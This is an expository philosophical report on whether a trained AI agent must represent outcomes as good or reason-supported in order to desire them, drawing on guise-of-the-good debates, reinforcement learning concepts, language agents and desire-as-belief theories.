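# Must a trained AI agent see an outcome as justified in order to want it?

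## Desires, reasons and trained agents

Philosophers use the word "desire" for wanting of every kind, from thirst to a lifelong ambition. We commonly explain what people do by citing their desires, as when we say that a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes there is some in the cupboard. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this wanting consists in. One view is that whoever wants something thinks of it as good in some way. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, traces this view back at least to Plato's early dialogues. Critics reply that animals and small children want plenty of things without thinking of them as good, and that adults sometimes do too.

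AI agents have added a new class of cases to the dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". It is natural to say that such an agent wants to finish its task, but whether this is literally true depends partly on what wanting requires. If it requires seeing an outcome as justified, then an agent that cannot see any outcome that way wants nothing, however persistently it works. If wanting is only a disposition to act, many more systems could have wants.

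### One desire and its effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) introduces the subject with Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, or feel the urge to if she has to wait. She will find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, her mind will keep returning to tea, and tea will seem to her like a good idea. In ordinary life these effects occur together, so nobody has to decide which of them is the desire and which only accompany it, but theories of desire disagree about this.

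On action-based theories, the most widely held kind, to want tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get one tea. Pleasure-based theorists hold that it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one has tea and displeasure when it seems that one does not. On good-based theories, to want tea is to believe that tea would be good, or for tea to appear good to one. Versions that appeal to belief, whether about goodness or about reasons, are called "desire-as-belief". On T. M. Scanlon's attention-based account, a person who wants tea has their attention drawn insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. On Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory, to want tea is to use representations of tea to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that he locates in the brain's dopamine system. Holistic theorists hold that a creature wants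 tea if it shows enough of these features together.

The action-based, pleasure-based and learning-based theories are non-cognitive because they all allow that a creature can want tea without representing it as good or as supported by a reason. The pleasure-based theory is also affective, because it treats feeling as part of desire.

A desire is intrinsic if a person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental if she wants it only as a means. Nora wants the kettle to boil only because she wants tea, so her desire is instrumental. Desires can also be standing or occurrent. Someone who has wanted new skates for two months has had a standing desire for them the whole time, and it becomes occurrent when it plays some part in her mental life, such as when she passes a shop window and stops. Both distinctions matter for machines, because a system may pursue an outcome only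 as a step towards another, and may store a goal for a long time before anything activates it.

People disagree about whether any machine has desires. Here, "desire-like state" means an internal state that plays some or all of the role that desire plays in people, whether or not it is a desire.

### Reasons, goodness and "justified"

The word "reason" has two uses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them with the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce obesity in children is a normative reason for it, which means it counts in the tax's favour. But suppose the minister is corrupt and acts because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her husband's profit is then her motivating reason, the consideration she acts on, but it doesn't justify the tax.

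A motivating reason can even be false. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so what he takes to support the killing is not a fact. The fact that he believes her unfaithful explains his act, but when he deliberates he is thinking about her conduct, not his own state of mind.

Many philosophers add that a motivating reason need not be a good one, but the agent must take it to be good. Donald Davidson wrote that from the agent's point of view there was "something to be said for the action". The guise of reasons is the thesis that whatever an agent wants or intentionally does appears to the agent to be supported by a normative reason. The guise of the good is the older thesis that it appears to the agent to be good in some respect. In this report's question, "justified" means either good in some respect or supported by a reason.

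The guise of the good uses "good" in a weak sense. The outcome need not really be good, as Othello shows. It also need not seem best overall, since a smoker can see something attractive in a cigarette that she thinks she ought to refuse. It need not seem morally good either. Tenenbaum points out that a psychopath indifferent to moral goodness is no counterexample, because he may still pursue what he takes to be good in some other way.

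The meaning of "seeing" an outcome as good matters more. On the most demanding reading, it means believing that the outcome is good, but a case of Gary Watson's challenges this reading. A squash player who has just lost feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent's face, though he does not believe there is any value in doing it. Defenders of the guise of the good often answer that the act still seems good to him for a moment, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Such an appearance of value resembles perception, and a person can have it while believing the opposite.

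Tracking what is good is less demanding than either. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, which usually means danger to the people in the house, but the alarm doesn't regard the smoke as bad. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Butlin draws a related distinction when he asks what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad. He considers two kinds of condition on a state that evaluates something. The first is that the state's input makes it vary with how good or bad the thing is. Butlin notes that a system could meet this condition by tracking a descriptive property, which may or may not be evaluative. The second is that the state's output motivates behaviour that amounts to a stance for or against the thing. Withdrawing from a rearing cobra is a stance against the cobra, but turning left at a junction purely from conditioning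 is not a stance towards the junction.

Researchers may well find a quantity inside a trained network that rises and falls with how well things are going by the standard used in training. This would show that the network tracks how well things are going by that standard. To show that anything seems good to the system, researchers would also need evidence about how the quantity affects the rest of the system. They would need still more evidence to show that the system believes the thing is good.

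### Necessary, sufficient or merely usual

Three claims about desire and goodness sound alike. The first is that representing an outcome as good, or as supported by a reason, is necessary for wanting it, so an agent wants only outcomes it represents in this way. The second is that such a representation is sufficient, so the agent wants every outcome it represents in this way. The third, more modest claim is that the desire and the representation usually occur together, though either can occur without the other.

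The guise of the good holds that an agent can want something only if it sees that thing as good. Tenenbaum notes that a more radical version adds the converse, that every evaluative judgement motivates. The simplest good-based theory has to accept both claims, because if wanting tea just is believing tea good, neither can occur without the other. But it is possible to accept the converse without the original claim. Davidson once proposed that a person who judges it better to do one thing than another also wants to do it more. This principle allows for someone who wants a thing while having no view about its value.

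Some depressed people still judge that seeing their friends would be good, but feel no pull towards it. Their case counts against the claim that judging something good is sufficient for wanting it, but not against the claim that it is necessary. Rats are a problem for the necessity claim, because a rat seems to want to get away from the cat, and it is hard to believe that a rat represents anything as good. Neither case counts against a holistic theory, on which believing that a thing is good only typically goes with wanting it.

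The three claims support different conclusions about an AI agent. Suppose investigators searched an agent thoroughly and found no representation of anything as good. If such a representation is necessary for desire, the agent wants nothing. If it only usually accompanies desire, the agent lacks one common sign of desire but may have the others. If the investigators did find such a representation, they could conclude straight away that the agent has desires only if they accepted that the representation is sufficient for desire. Whether an agent *must* see an outcome as justified in order to want it is a question about necessity, and evidence that bears only on sufficiency does not answer it.

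In response to counterexamples, some defenders of the guise of the good have narrowed the thesis to normal or otherwise privileged cases of desire and action. Even if the narrower thesis is true of reflective adults, we may learn little from it about a trained network, which could fall outside the privileged cases, as a rat might.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by letting it act and scoring the results. Haas sets out the terms for philosophers in *Reinforcement learning*. The agent is whatever makes the decisions. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, which may include parts of its own body. Reward is a number the agent receives when it enters certain states or takes certain actions. The policy is the function that determines which action the agent takes, given what it has observed so far. Training uses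 the reward to adjust the policy so that total reward over time goes up.

Reward differs from value. The value of a state is the total future reward that an agent can expect from there if it keeps to a given policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. In symbols, the value of a state *s* is the expected sum

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …],

where *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Haas illustrates the difference with coffee. Drinking it is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, yet grinding has value because it leads to drinking. Put numbers to this: drinking brings a reward of 1, every other step brings 0, and γ is 0.9. Then drinking is worth 1, brewing, one step earlier, is worth 0.9, and grinding, a step before that, 0.81.

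An agent has to learn these figures. A value estimate is its prediction of total future reward, which it revises with experience. (Some algorithms adjust the policy directly and make no value estimates.) The coffee case looks like the contrast between intrinsic and instrumental desire, and Haas describes reward as a quantity of "intrinsic desirability" assigned to states. But this vocabulary should not settle the matter, because a researcher can assign desirability to a state that the agent does not represent as desirable.

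The word "reward" is also misleading because it suggests a treat that the agent receives and enjoys. In machine learning, the researcher designs the reward to convey what the agent should achieve. Butlin describes a simple network that passes each input through once and learns without a model of its environment. The training procedure uses the reward only after the network has produced an output, to change the network's weights, the numerical settings that determine how it responds. The reward therefore doesn't affect how the network processed that input. This isn't true of all systems, because some designs include past rewards in the input.

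### From text prediction to a language agent

A large language model starts differently, with pre-training, in which developers train a network to predict how documents in a vast body of text continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why this narrow task teaches a network so much. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some grasp of multiplication. Continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, while David secretly wants the same job, requires a model of what each of them believes and wants. The resulting base model can produce text in the manner of many different characters, or personas.

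In the next stage, called post-training, developers give the base model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its weights to make helpful and accurate replies from the Assistant more likely and harmful ones less likely. Post-training can include reinforcement learning, which assigns rewards to the model's replies, so the terms "reward" and "policy" apply to language models as well.

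Marks and colleagues favour the view that post-training mostly refines one of the many characters the network can already produce. If so, either the network or the Assistant it portrays might have desires. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the same idea, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals people can discuss although he is not real. It is unclear from the comparison whether the Assistant's goals are any more real than Hamlet's. It is also uncertain how much of an assistant's behaviour this view explains. Anthropic leaves open whether post-training gives the system goals of its own beyond producing plausible text, and notes that developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025.

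A language model by itself only maps text to text. It becomes a language agent when developers connect it to memory, tools or planning steps so that it can pursue a task. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) uses the example of Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a written backstory and a "memory stream", a running file of observations in plain English. The program repeatedly prompts the language model to judge which memories are important, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day. One inhabitant's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. With that sentence in its file, the agent went round the town inviting the others and asking what they would like to do at the party. The best candidate for a desire here is the sentence somebody typed about the party, together with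 how the rest of the system uses it.

These systems may not all be agents in a sense that matters to philosophy. *The agency in language agents*, a paper listed on PhilPeople, questions whether language agents are agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems trained by reward meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of the environment to look ahead may even act for reasons in some sense. According to *Machine learning, functions and goals*, reinforcement learning is sensitive to the later effects of a system's outputs, and so produces systems that exploit those effects. Supervised learning, in which a system learns to match given answers, does not produce such systems. By that standard, a base model, trained only to match existing text, would seem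 to fall short of agency, though post-training by reward could change that.

### Desire and welfare

Desire theories of welfare hold that life goes well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. If such a theory is right and an AI agent has desires, people could harm the agent by frustrating them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing language agents do have welfare, but *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* disputes that the leading theories imply this. The disagreement is partly about how much it takes to have a desire. Many desire theorists count only "genuine" desires towards welfare, to exclude certain compulsions. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that if a genuine desire has to involve conscious experience, an AI system without consciousness might have desires and still have no welfare.

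## The argument that wanting something requires seeing a reason for it

Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* defines the guise of the good as the thesis that an agent can want something, or intentionally pursue it, only "if and because" it seems good to the agent in some respect. The "because" means that its seeming good must produce the desire or action, not just accompany it. A man who wants a swim may also think that swimming is healthy, but if that thought has nothing to do with his wanting to swim, it doesn't make his desire fit the thesis.

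Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, adds that the agent's own access to the good must guide the action. A shopper might pick the healthier food only because of where the shop put it, without noticing that influence. She ends up with something good, but not because she saw anything good in it. Training could likewise produce an AI agent that reliably reaches good outcomes without seeing them as good, and such an agent would not meet this condition.

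Philosophers disagree about what the thesis covers. Some, including Tenenbaum, apply it to desire. Others apply it to intentions or intentional actions, and the weakest version covers only actions done for a reason. The squash player's urge to hit his opponent is a problem for a thesis about desire, but not for one about action if he never acts on the urge. Similarly, even if nobody can act for a reason without seeing some good in the act, an AI agent might still be able to want something without seeing any good in it.

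Schueler, in a review of the 2010 essay collection *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good*, describes the thesis as a conceptual one about what action and motivation are. Its defenders do not offer it as a generalisation from watching people. Those in the collection seem to take it to be about rational agents, because they think we can understand intention and agency only as features of rational agents.

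### From Socrates to Davidson

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that "every soul pursues the good". Kirwin points out in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* that Plato's Socrates held an extreme version of the view, on which nobody ever errs willingly. This version rules out akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting against one's better judgement. Most later supporters accept that akrasia happens, because they require only that the agent see some good in what she does.

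Early modern philosophers argued about which comes first, the desire or the apparent good. Orsi writes in *The modern guise of the good* that the scholastic philosopher Francisco Suárez followed Aquinas in holding that a thing's goodness moves a rational being by serving as its goal. Hobbes rejected causation by goals. He held that the desire itself causes the action, and that calling its object good only indicates that getting it would satisfy the desire. Tenenbaum regards this as a trivial version of the thesis, since it explains goodness by desire and so leaves no independent goodness for desire to aim at.

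Locke at first held that we always pursue the greatest apparent good, but later traced action to a felt "uneasiness". Leibniz explicitly endorsed the guise of the good. Kant discussed it as "the old formula of the Schools" and restated it as a claim about what we will when reason directs us. After Kant it drew relatively little attention until Elizabeth Anscombe revived it in *Intention* (1957).

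Donald Davidson came to the thesis by treating action as something like the conclusion of an inference. In his example, which Velleman examines in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. One premise leading to this action is "Adding sage will improve the taste". The other expresses the cook's desire, and Davidson argued that its natural expression is evaluative, for example "It is desirable to improve the taste". Together, these premises give the cook a case for adding the sage. Nothing of interest would follow if the second premise were simply "I improve the taste".

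### Mud, radios and the intelligibility argument

Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud or, in another version, a twig of mountain ash. When asked what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, suggests answers that would help us understand him, such as that he wants to pretend to be a witch or to make a centrepiece for his dining room. If he has no such answer, Anscombe thinks we can only conclude that he is "a babbling loon".

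Anscombe called a helpful answer to "Why do you want that?" a "desirability characterisation". Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* explains her view as being that some series of such questions must end in an answer that presents the thing as desirable, after which it is pointless or impossible to ask again. Someone who wants mud for her skin because it is soothing has reached such an answer. Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981) quotes Anscombe as saying that the good a person has in mind must "really be one of the many forms of good". So the person may be wrong that mud soothes the skin, but being soothed must really be a good of some kind.

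Radio Man, Warren Quinn's example, is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio within reach. He doesn't do it to hear music or the news, or to bring about anything else. As Boswell describes him, he has no idea what the point of turning on radios might be.

Philosophers often appeal to such cases in support of the guise of the good but, Boswell observes, they rarely set out the argument at length. It can run as follows:

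1. When someone acts on a desire, the desire makes the action intelligible to her, by showing her some point in it.
2. A state that merely pushes her towards an act does not show her any point in it.
3. Only a state that presents its object as in some way worth pursuing could show her a point.
4. So a desire presents its object as in some way worth pursuing.

The argument needs its third line because Radio Man's case shows at most that a push is not enough for desire. The missing element might be something other than apparent worth.

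### Does a desire always make sense of the act?

Boswell distinguishes two senses of "intelligible". Anscombe asks whether anyone could make sense of the man who says he wants mud, while Quinn asks what sense the man with the radios can make of his own behaviour. Boswell illustrates Quinn's sense with a man called Dave, who one night knelt in the road in front of an approaching car. When the driver got out and demanded an explanation, Dave had none, and 25 years later he still didn't understand why he had done it. If therapy then uncovered an unconscious motive, the therapist would have an explanation, but Dave would still have seen no reason for kneeling at the time.

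Plenty of ordinary behaviour seems to count against the claim that desires always show us a point in what we do. People doodle, and Anscombe herself allowed that someone might answer "Why are you doing that?" with "No particular reason". Kirwin describes a person who brushes her fingers along a wall as she passes, without aiming to learn what it feels like or to achieve anything else. It seems odd to deny that she wanted to touch the wall.

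A defender can reply that such states are urges or habits, and that only states that make sense to the agent are desires. Yao argues this way about a woman whose obsessive-compulsive disorder makes her wash her hands seven times before she leaves home. She need not see this as a good thing to do, and Yao doubts that we would call her motivation a desire. But if we use "desire" this way, the first premise becomes true by definition, and the conclusion applies only to states that make sense to the agent.

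Yao largely accepts this limit. She writes that defenders of the guise of the good need not deny that other mental states can move us. They are interested in the states that move us as rational, perceptive agents, whom others can hold to account. We can resent a cruel man or admire a kind one because we understand what he is after. If a man carefully lays all his green books on his roof and cannot explain why, we stop criticising him and start to manage him, study him or keep our distance. Yao borrows this contrast from P. F. Strawson, who distinguished viewing someone objectively, as a case, from taking part in a relationship with him. The intelligibility argument is therefore most plausible as an argument about the desires of beings with whom we can have such a relationship.

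### Does a push ever make sense of the act?

Michael Smith discusses a man who has always had a yen to drink a can of paint. Smith thinks the yen partially justifies the act, in the sense that we can explain the act by citing what motivates him. Yao replies that if the act baffled us before, learning that he has always felt this way doesn't help.

Kieran Setiya, one of the main critics of the guise of the good, considers a man who wants a drink from a vending machine and puts his coin in a nearby pencil sharpener. Setiya suggests that we can understand this as an action once we learn that someone conditioned the man to do it. Yao thinks learning this might instead make the man look more like a mechanism. This example is the closest in the literature to an agent whose motivation comes from training.

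Smith and Setiya are surely right that a push can explain why someone acts. If we know about the conditioning, we can predict what the man will do with his next coin. But the second premise is about whether the push shows him a point in doing it, and conditioning does not show him one. Yao adds that the usual additions to a push do not show him one either. The man with the green books may work carefully and be able to stop whenever he likes, so a lack of control is not the problem. If the paint drinker also wanted to have his yen, or felt excited by paint, he would be at least as puzzling as before. An artist who cannot stop to eat or sleep until she has finished a painting has much less control, but we understand her easily because we can see what she sees in the work.

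James Lenman and Tenenbaum raise a different doubt about Anscombe's case, suggesting that "I want a saucer of mud" may sound odd only because it is incomplete, since a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs. Yao answers that completing the sentence doesn't help, because "I want to eat the saucer of mud" is grammatical but we still don't understand the man who says it.

### Does the missing point have to be a good?

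Setiya argues that seeing an act as good does not make it intelligible. Suppose a woman drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. If this puzzles us, learning that she considers her love of Sophocles a good reason to drink coffee will not help. Dave's case also supports this view. It had seemed to him that he should kneel in the road, and even that doing so made "perfect sense", but he could not say what the point was.

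Boswell replies that the act must appear to have some substantive evaluative property, and not merely to be good. The mud has to strike the man as good in some definite way, for example as soothing or beautiful. This answers Setiya, but it makes the guise of the good more demanding, because an agent now needs a grasp of particular goods to act for a reason. Yao similarly argues that the thesis can separate intelligible desires from unintelligible ones only if it restricts the relevant goods to those we recognise as plausible human values.

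Yao then argues that the point need not be a good. If we ask someone why she wants a particular stone and she says "Because it's so shiny!", we understand her without having to suppose that she regards shininess as good. Human beings are naturally attracted to some qualities, and Yao thinks that a desire is intelligible if its object appears to have one. Drinking paint and counting blades of grass have no such quality, so Yao calls them "adesirable" rather than undesirable or bad.

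A defender might dismiss a liking for shiny things as a crude appetite, like a taste for sugar, which the thesis was never meant to cover. But Yao also discusses attraction to charm in conversation, which is not a blind craving, because it becomes more discerning as people learn to tell real charm from flattery. Yet someone can be charmed without thinking that charm is good for anything. The defender could insist that whatever attracts us seems good to us, but this needs an argument. Diotima offers one in Plato's *Symposium*, where she describes attraction to beautiful bodies as the start of an ascent towards the Good itself, but few people today would accept that account of attraction.

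If Yao is right, the intelligibility argument supports a weaker conclusion than the guise of the good. An intelligible desire must present its object as having some feature that attracts the agent, but that feature need not seem good to the agent. Radio Man's state does not present its object as having any such feature.

### Explaining an act and justifying it

Velleman thinks the guise of the good comes from conflating two accounts of how people act. In the first, which he calls the story of motivation, a man wants to know the time, believes that looking at his watch will tell him, and so looks. Nothing in the content of this desire and belief counts in favour of looking. If he had been averse to knowing the time, the same belief would have led him to ignore his watch. In the second, the story of rational guidance, the man looks because he appreciates that some consideration counts in favour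 of looking.

Davidson in effect merged the two accounts, being moved by a desire and following a justification, by treating the desire as a judgement. If wanting to know the time is accepting that it would be good to know it, then a man moved by that desire is already following a justification. One objection is that young children want things before they have the concept of desirability, and weaker accounts of "seeing as good" try to accommodate them. Velleman also notes that Davidson often calls the evaluation only the natural expression of the desire. But a person can act on a desire without being able to express it, so this more cautious wording does not show that the person has grasped anything that justifies the act.

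The "direction of fit" of a desire does not show that the desire includes a value judgement. Philosophers use this term for the difference between a belief, which should match the world, and a desire, which is for the world to match it. Someone who believes that it is raining treats rain as a fact, while someone who wants rain treats it as something to be brought about. Velleman allows people to call this second attitude regarding rain as "good", but denies that they have thereby described a value judgement. The agent is set on changing the world, but it doesn't follow that the agent has found anything to recommend the change. Likewise, a representation that works as a goal in an AI system is not, for that reason alone, a favourable view of what it represents.

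Setiya objects that an agent can act intentionally for a reason without taking it to be a good one. He gives the example of a man who smokes a whole pack of cigarettes tonight because he is quitting at midnight. The man knows that quitting does nothing to justify smoking them, and he will not even enjoy them. According to Setiya, he still acts intentionally and for a reason. Similarly, someone acting from self-hatred might give "It will ruin things for me" as her reason.

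A general argument lies behind these examples. "She is doing it because *p*" is consistent with "*p* is no reason to do it", so Setiya sees no reason why an agent couldn't believe both about herself. Tenenbaum replies that two claims can be consistent even though nobody can sensibly believe both about herself. It may be raining while I don't believe that it is, but I can't sensibly think "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". This puzzle, made famous by the philosopher G. E. Moore, shows that Setiya needs more than the consistency of the two claims. But it doesn't rule out the smoker, and many people will find him familiar.

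Joseph Raz, a prominent defender of the guise of the good, replied that an account like Setiya's cannot distinguish intentional acts from outbursts. "She killed him in order to inherit his money" establishes that the killing was intentional, but "She killed him because she felt a sudden rush of rage" does not. Raz concluded that something must explain why the agent decided to go along with an impulse instead of resisting it. Schueler accepts this but points out that the explanation need not be something the agent sees as good. Her reason for giving in might be "It will ruin things for me", unless we have already assumed that only something that seems good to her could be her reason.

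Kirwin agrees with Setiya that people sometimes act intentionally while seeing no good in what they do, so she gives up the guise of the good as a necessary condition on intentional action. But she thinks such actions are defective as intentional actions. If we ask the smoker why he is really doing it, he can only repeat his first answer, and he may ask himself the same question in frustration. He relates to his own behaviour almost as an observer would, although he could stop at any moment. Kirwin thinks seeing some good in what one does is a mark of full agency, which the smoker lacks.

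### Williams's extra step

Bernard Williams made an objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that doesn't depend on unusual people. He was attacking a Kantian argument that an agent who wants various outcomes must think them good, and must therefore think her freedom good too, since she needs it to secure them. Williams denied the first claim because he thought it took an "extra step" to go from wanting something to thinking it good.

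Orsi finds three arguments in the short passage where Williams says this. One is that calling a thing "good", in the ordinary sense of the word, means supposing, however vaguely, that other people could recognise it as good too. But a man can want to walk down every street in his town without supposing that anyone else could see merit in it. Williams held that the man need not think the walk would be good for him either, because what is good for a person concerns their longer-term interests or well-being, and many of our wants are more immediate.

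The remaining argument is a thought experiment about a woman who sees value only in finishing a novel. If wanting a thing involved seeing value in it, she could have no other desires, since each would give her something else to value. But surely she could also want a biscuit, and if so, she would want it without seeing any value in it.

A defender of the guise of the good can reply that she need only see the biscuit as good in some respect. She can notice that it would taste nice while caring only about the novel. The defender might add that the biscuit need only seem good to her, without her judging that it is. Orsi considers replies that change the kind of goodness involved and replies that require something weaker than judgment, and concludes that neither kind succeeds. He also argues that replacing goodness with normative reasons does not help.

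The first reply seems better than Orsi allows when we know what the respect is. A biscuit's taste is a good answer to "What do you see in it?" The reply is harder to defend when we can say only that she is drawn to it. Tenenbaum reports that Velleman, in later work, and Peter Railton press this point as a dilemma. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, we do not always aim at it. If it means whatever we aim at, the thesis is true but trivial. Philip Clark answers that a notion of the good life can be very general and still have a meaning that does not depend on what people pursue. Defenders need such a notion, because without it the only way to look for the good an agent sees in an outcome would be to check whether the agent pursues it.

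### Wanting the bad

Some people seem to want things because those things are bad. Michael Stocker described people in foul or desperate moods who want to destroy something because it is very valuable to them or to others. Augustine wrote that as a boy he stole pears with no motive "except wickedness itself". These cases are harder for the guise of the good to explain than mere indifference, because the badness itself attracts the agent.

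Defenders answer that such people do see their acts as good in some respect. A cruel person, for example, may enjoy having power over someone else. Anscombe similarly argued that Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who declares "Evil be thou my good", rejects moral goodness but still values liberty. She imagines that if we asked him what the good of evil is, he would reply that goodness is servile and inglorious, and that choosing evil keeps his will free.

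Velleman complained that this makes Satan "rather sappy", since he turns out to love the good. He wanted a theory of action that allows for a Satan who opposes every kind of goodness. Kirwin remarks that nobody who has spent much time with a person who ruthlessly pursues his own liberty and glory would call that person sappy.

Later in the same paper, however, Velleman allows that acting for reasons requires caring about doing what is justified or, in his preferred phrase, what makes sense. He thinks that in a mood of despair it makes sense to do what is bad, so his Satan sees no good in what he does but still sees it as fitting. Anyone who states the thesis in terms of reasons, as Gregory does, could accept that such a Satan is possible. Velleman's Satan is therefore not an example of an agent who wants something without seeing it as justified, but Setiya's smoker is.

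Examples can't easily settle the matter, because a defender of this view can nearly always suggest some good that the agent might have seen. Gary Watson described a man who believes that sexual desire is the work of the devil and gives him no reason to act on it. If he acts on it anyway, the defender might suggest that he saw some good in the pleasure. But as Kirwin points out, the man thinks that taking pleasure in the devil's work makes it worse. The defender could still say that part of him sees the pleasure as good, or that he is deceiving himself. Kirwin prefers to take such people at their word, which seems reasonable when the only evidence that the man saw some good in the act is that he did it.

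### An agent trained only to turn on radios

Suppose engineers train a robot by giving it a reward of 1 whenever it turns on a radio and 0 otherwise. After training, it searches rooms for radios, plugs them in and fetches keys to cupboards where radios are locked away. Suppose also that researchers examine its network and find no favourable view of radios or of turning them on. (The value estimates it learned in training might count as such a view, depending on what value estimates represent.) Does the robot want nothing, or does it want to turn on radios, but not in the way a reflective person wants things?

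If the guise of the good is true of all desire, the robot wants nothing. But the Radio Man case does not establish this. His behaviour is strange because he is a person who can usually see some point in what he does, but here he cannot. If the robot cannot consider its own actions and ask what they are for, its behaviour does not seem senseless to it the way kneeling in the road did to Dave. It also cannot be alienated from its actions as Kirwin's smoker is, because that requires a view of oneself. The premise that desires show an agent the point of her actions came from cases in which the agent could consider her own actions.

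A defender could say that the robot, like a thermostat, wants nothing because it cannot make sense of its actions, but the intelligibility argument does not prove that desire requires this capacity. The argument starts from desires that make sense to the people who have them, and concludes that such desires present their objects as worth pursuing. To apply this conclusion to the robot, the defender must also claim that all desires are of that kind. Some of the defenders whom Schueler discusses think that agency belongs only to rational agents, but that is an additional commitment, and it may imply that animals and small children have no desires either.

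Because the robot has no favourable view of what it does, it does not act for a reason in the full sense that interests Boswell. We can explain why it fetches a key by saying that it is trying to reach a radio, but we can give no desirability characterisation to explain why it turns the radio on. Nor does it have a reason in Setiya's weaker sense, if that requires it to take some consideration as its own ground for acting, as the smoker does. It would also make no sense to resent the robot for turning on a radio at three in the morning, though we might well be annoyed.

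On Yao's account, the researchers could ask a less demanding question, which is whether the robot represents some quality of radios that attracts it, as shininess attracts a person, or only reacts when it detects a radio. Yao's limits on intelligible attraction concern what humans find attractive, so a machine could pursue things that don't attract us and still count as wanting them. But she also requires the agent to represent the quality that attracts it, which a simple reflex would not do.

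Suppose a simpler machine presses a switch whenever a radio passes under its arm. Neither it nor the robot sees anything good in radios, so the guise of the good implies that neither wants the radio on. Yet the robot is a much better candidate for wanting this, because it finds another way to turn the radio on when something blocks the first. This flexibility does not prove that the robot has a desire, since a defender of the guise of the good can describe it as a more elaborate push. To decide whether that description is correct, we need an account of which pushes count as wanting, and the intelligibility argument does not provide one.

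## Desire as a belief about reasons

One account of wanting identifies desires with beliefs of a certain kind. On the older version, to want something is to believe that it is good. On a newer version, to want to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. The philosopher Alex Gregory defends the newer version in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (2017). If he wants to read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, his desire is the belief that he has a reason to read it, perhaps because it will be fun. If he believes he has a reason to buy a scarf because he lost his old one, then he wants to buy one.

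Both versions of desire-as-belief demand more than the guise of the good does. They require a belief, so it isn't enough for the thing to seem good for a moment to someone who believes the opposite. They also make the belief sufficient for desire as well as necessary. On Gregory's version, the robot that searches for radios wants to turn them on only if it believes it has a reason to.

As with the guise of the good, the reason need not be moral or decisive. In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Gregory explains a desire's strength by how weighty the person believes the reason to be. But the belief has to be about her own reasons. Someone can judge that a friend should call his mother, or that Caesar ought to have crossed the Rubicon, without becoming disposed to do anything about it.

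### Why reasons rather than goodness

Gregory understands desire as a belief about reasons rather than about goodness, partly because some agents, such as Velleman's Satan, seem to want what they think is bad. Michael Stocker described a person who, in a fit of guilt, wants to make her own life worse. Gregory finds it plausible that she believes she has a reason to do this. For example, she might think she deserves to be miserable without thinking that her misery would be good.

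This change doesn't help with Setiya's smoker, who sees nothing that justifies finishing the pack. Gregory would have to say that the smoker believes in some other reason for smoking, or that he doesn't really want to smoke.

Framing desire in terms of reasons for action also narrows the theory. Gregory analyses only desires to act, and he assumes that other desires are really desires to act so as to bring something about. This assumption is hard to apply to someone who wishes she had never been born, since she knows she can do nothing about it. This problem matters less for AI agents, whose goals usually concern things they can affect.

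### The case for the view

One argument starts from a puzzle about moral motivation. It seems that moral judgements are beliefs, that they can move us to act, and that only desires can move us to act. Gregory accepts all three claims, which are consistent only if some beliefs are desires.

The argument that desires are beliefs about reasons relies heavily on the claim that only desires motivate. In *Desire as Belief*, Gregory supports this claim by pointing out how well it explains ordinary actions. If someone does twenty jumping jacks, we infer that she wants to achieve something and believes that jumping jacks will help her do it. A reviewer of the book in *Mind* offers a counterexample. Kunal is exhausted when a friend asks whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. He says that he doesn't much want to, but thinks he has most reason to help, so he goes. Gregory can reply that Kunal must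 want to help, or he would stay at home. The reviewer answers that people sometimes use "want" for any state that directs them towards a goal, and sometimes for something more specific. Kunal does want to help in the broad sense, but in that sense the claim that only desires motivate is close to trivial, and we learn little from it about the narrower state that philosophers usually mean by "desire".

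Gregory's argument from evidence does not depend on this claim. If you want to vote Conservative, he might get you to give up the desire by showing you there are no good reasons to vote that way. If he asks whether you want his spare plane ticket to China, you will think about the sights, the food and the weather. Beliefs respond to evidence, so if desires are beliefs about reasons, we should expect them to respond to evidence about reasons.

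Gregory adds two examples about films. The trailer for the remake of *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling, but critics and friends had told him that the film was terrible, and he didn't much want to see it. The trailer for *The King's Speech* looked dull, but he had heard that the film was excellent, and he wanted to see it enough to make sacrifices for it. In both cases his desire followed what he believed about the film rather than how it appeared to him. He thinks this counts against theories that say a desire is an appearance of value, because what other people tell us does not normally change how things look.

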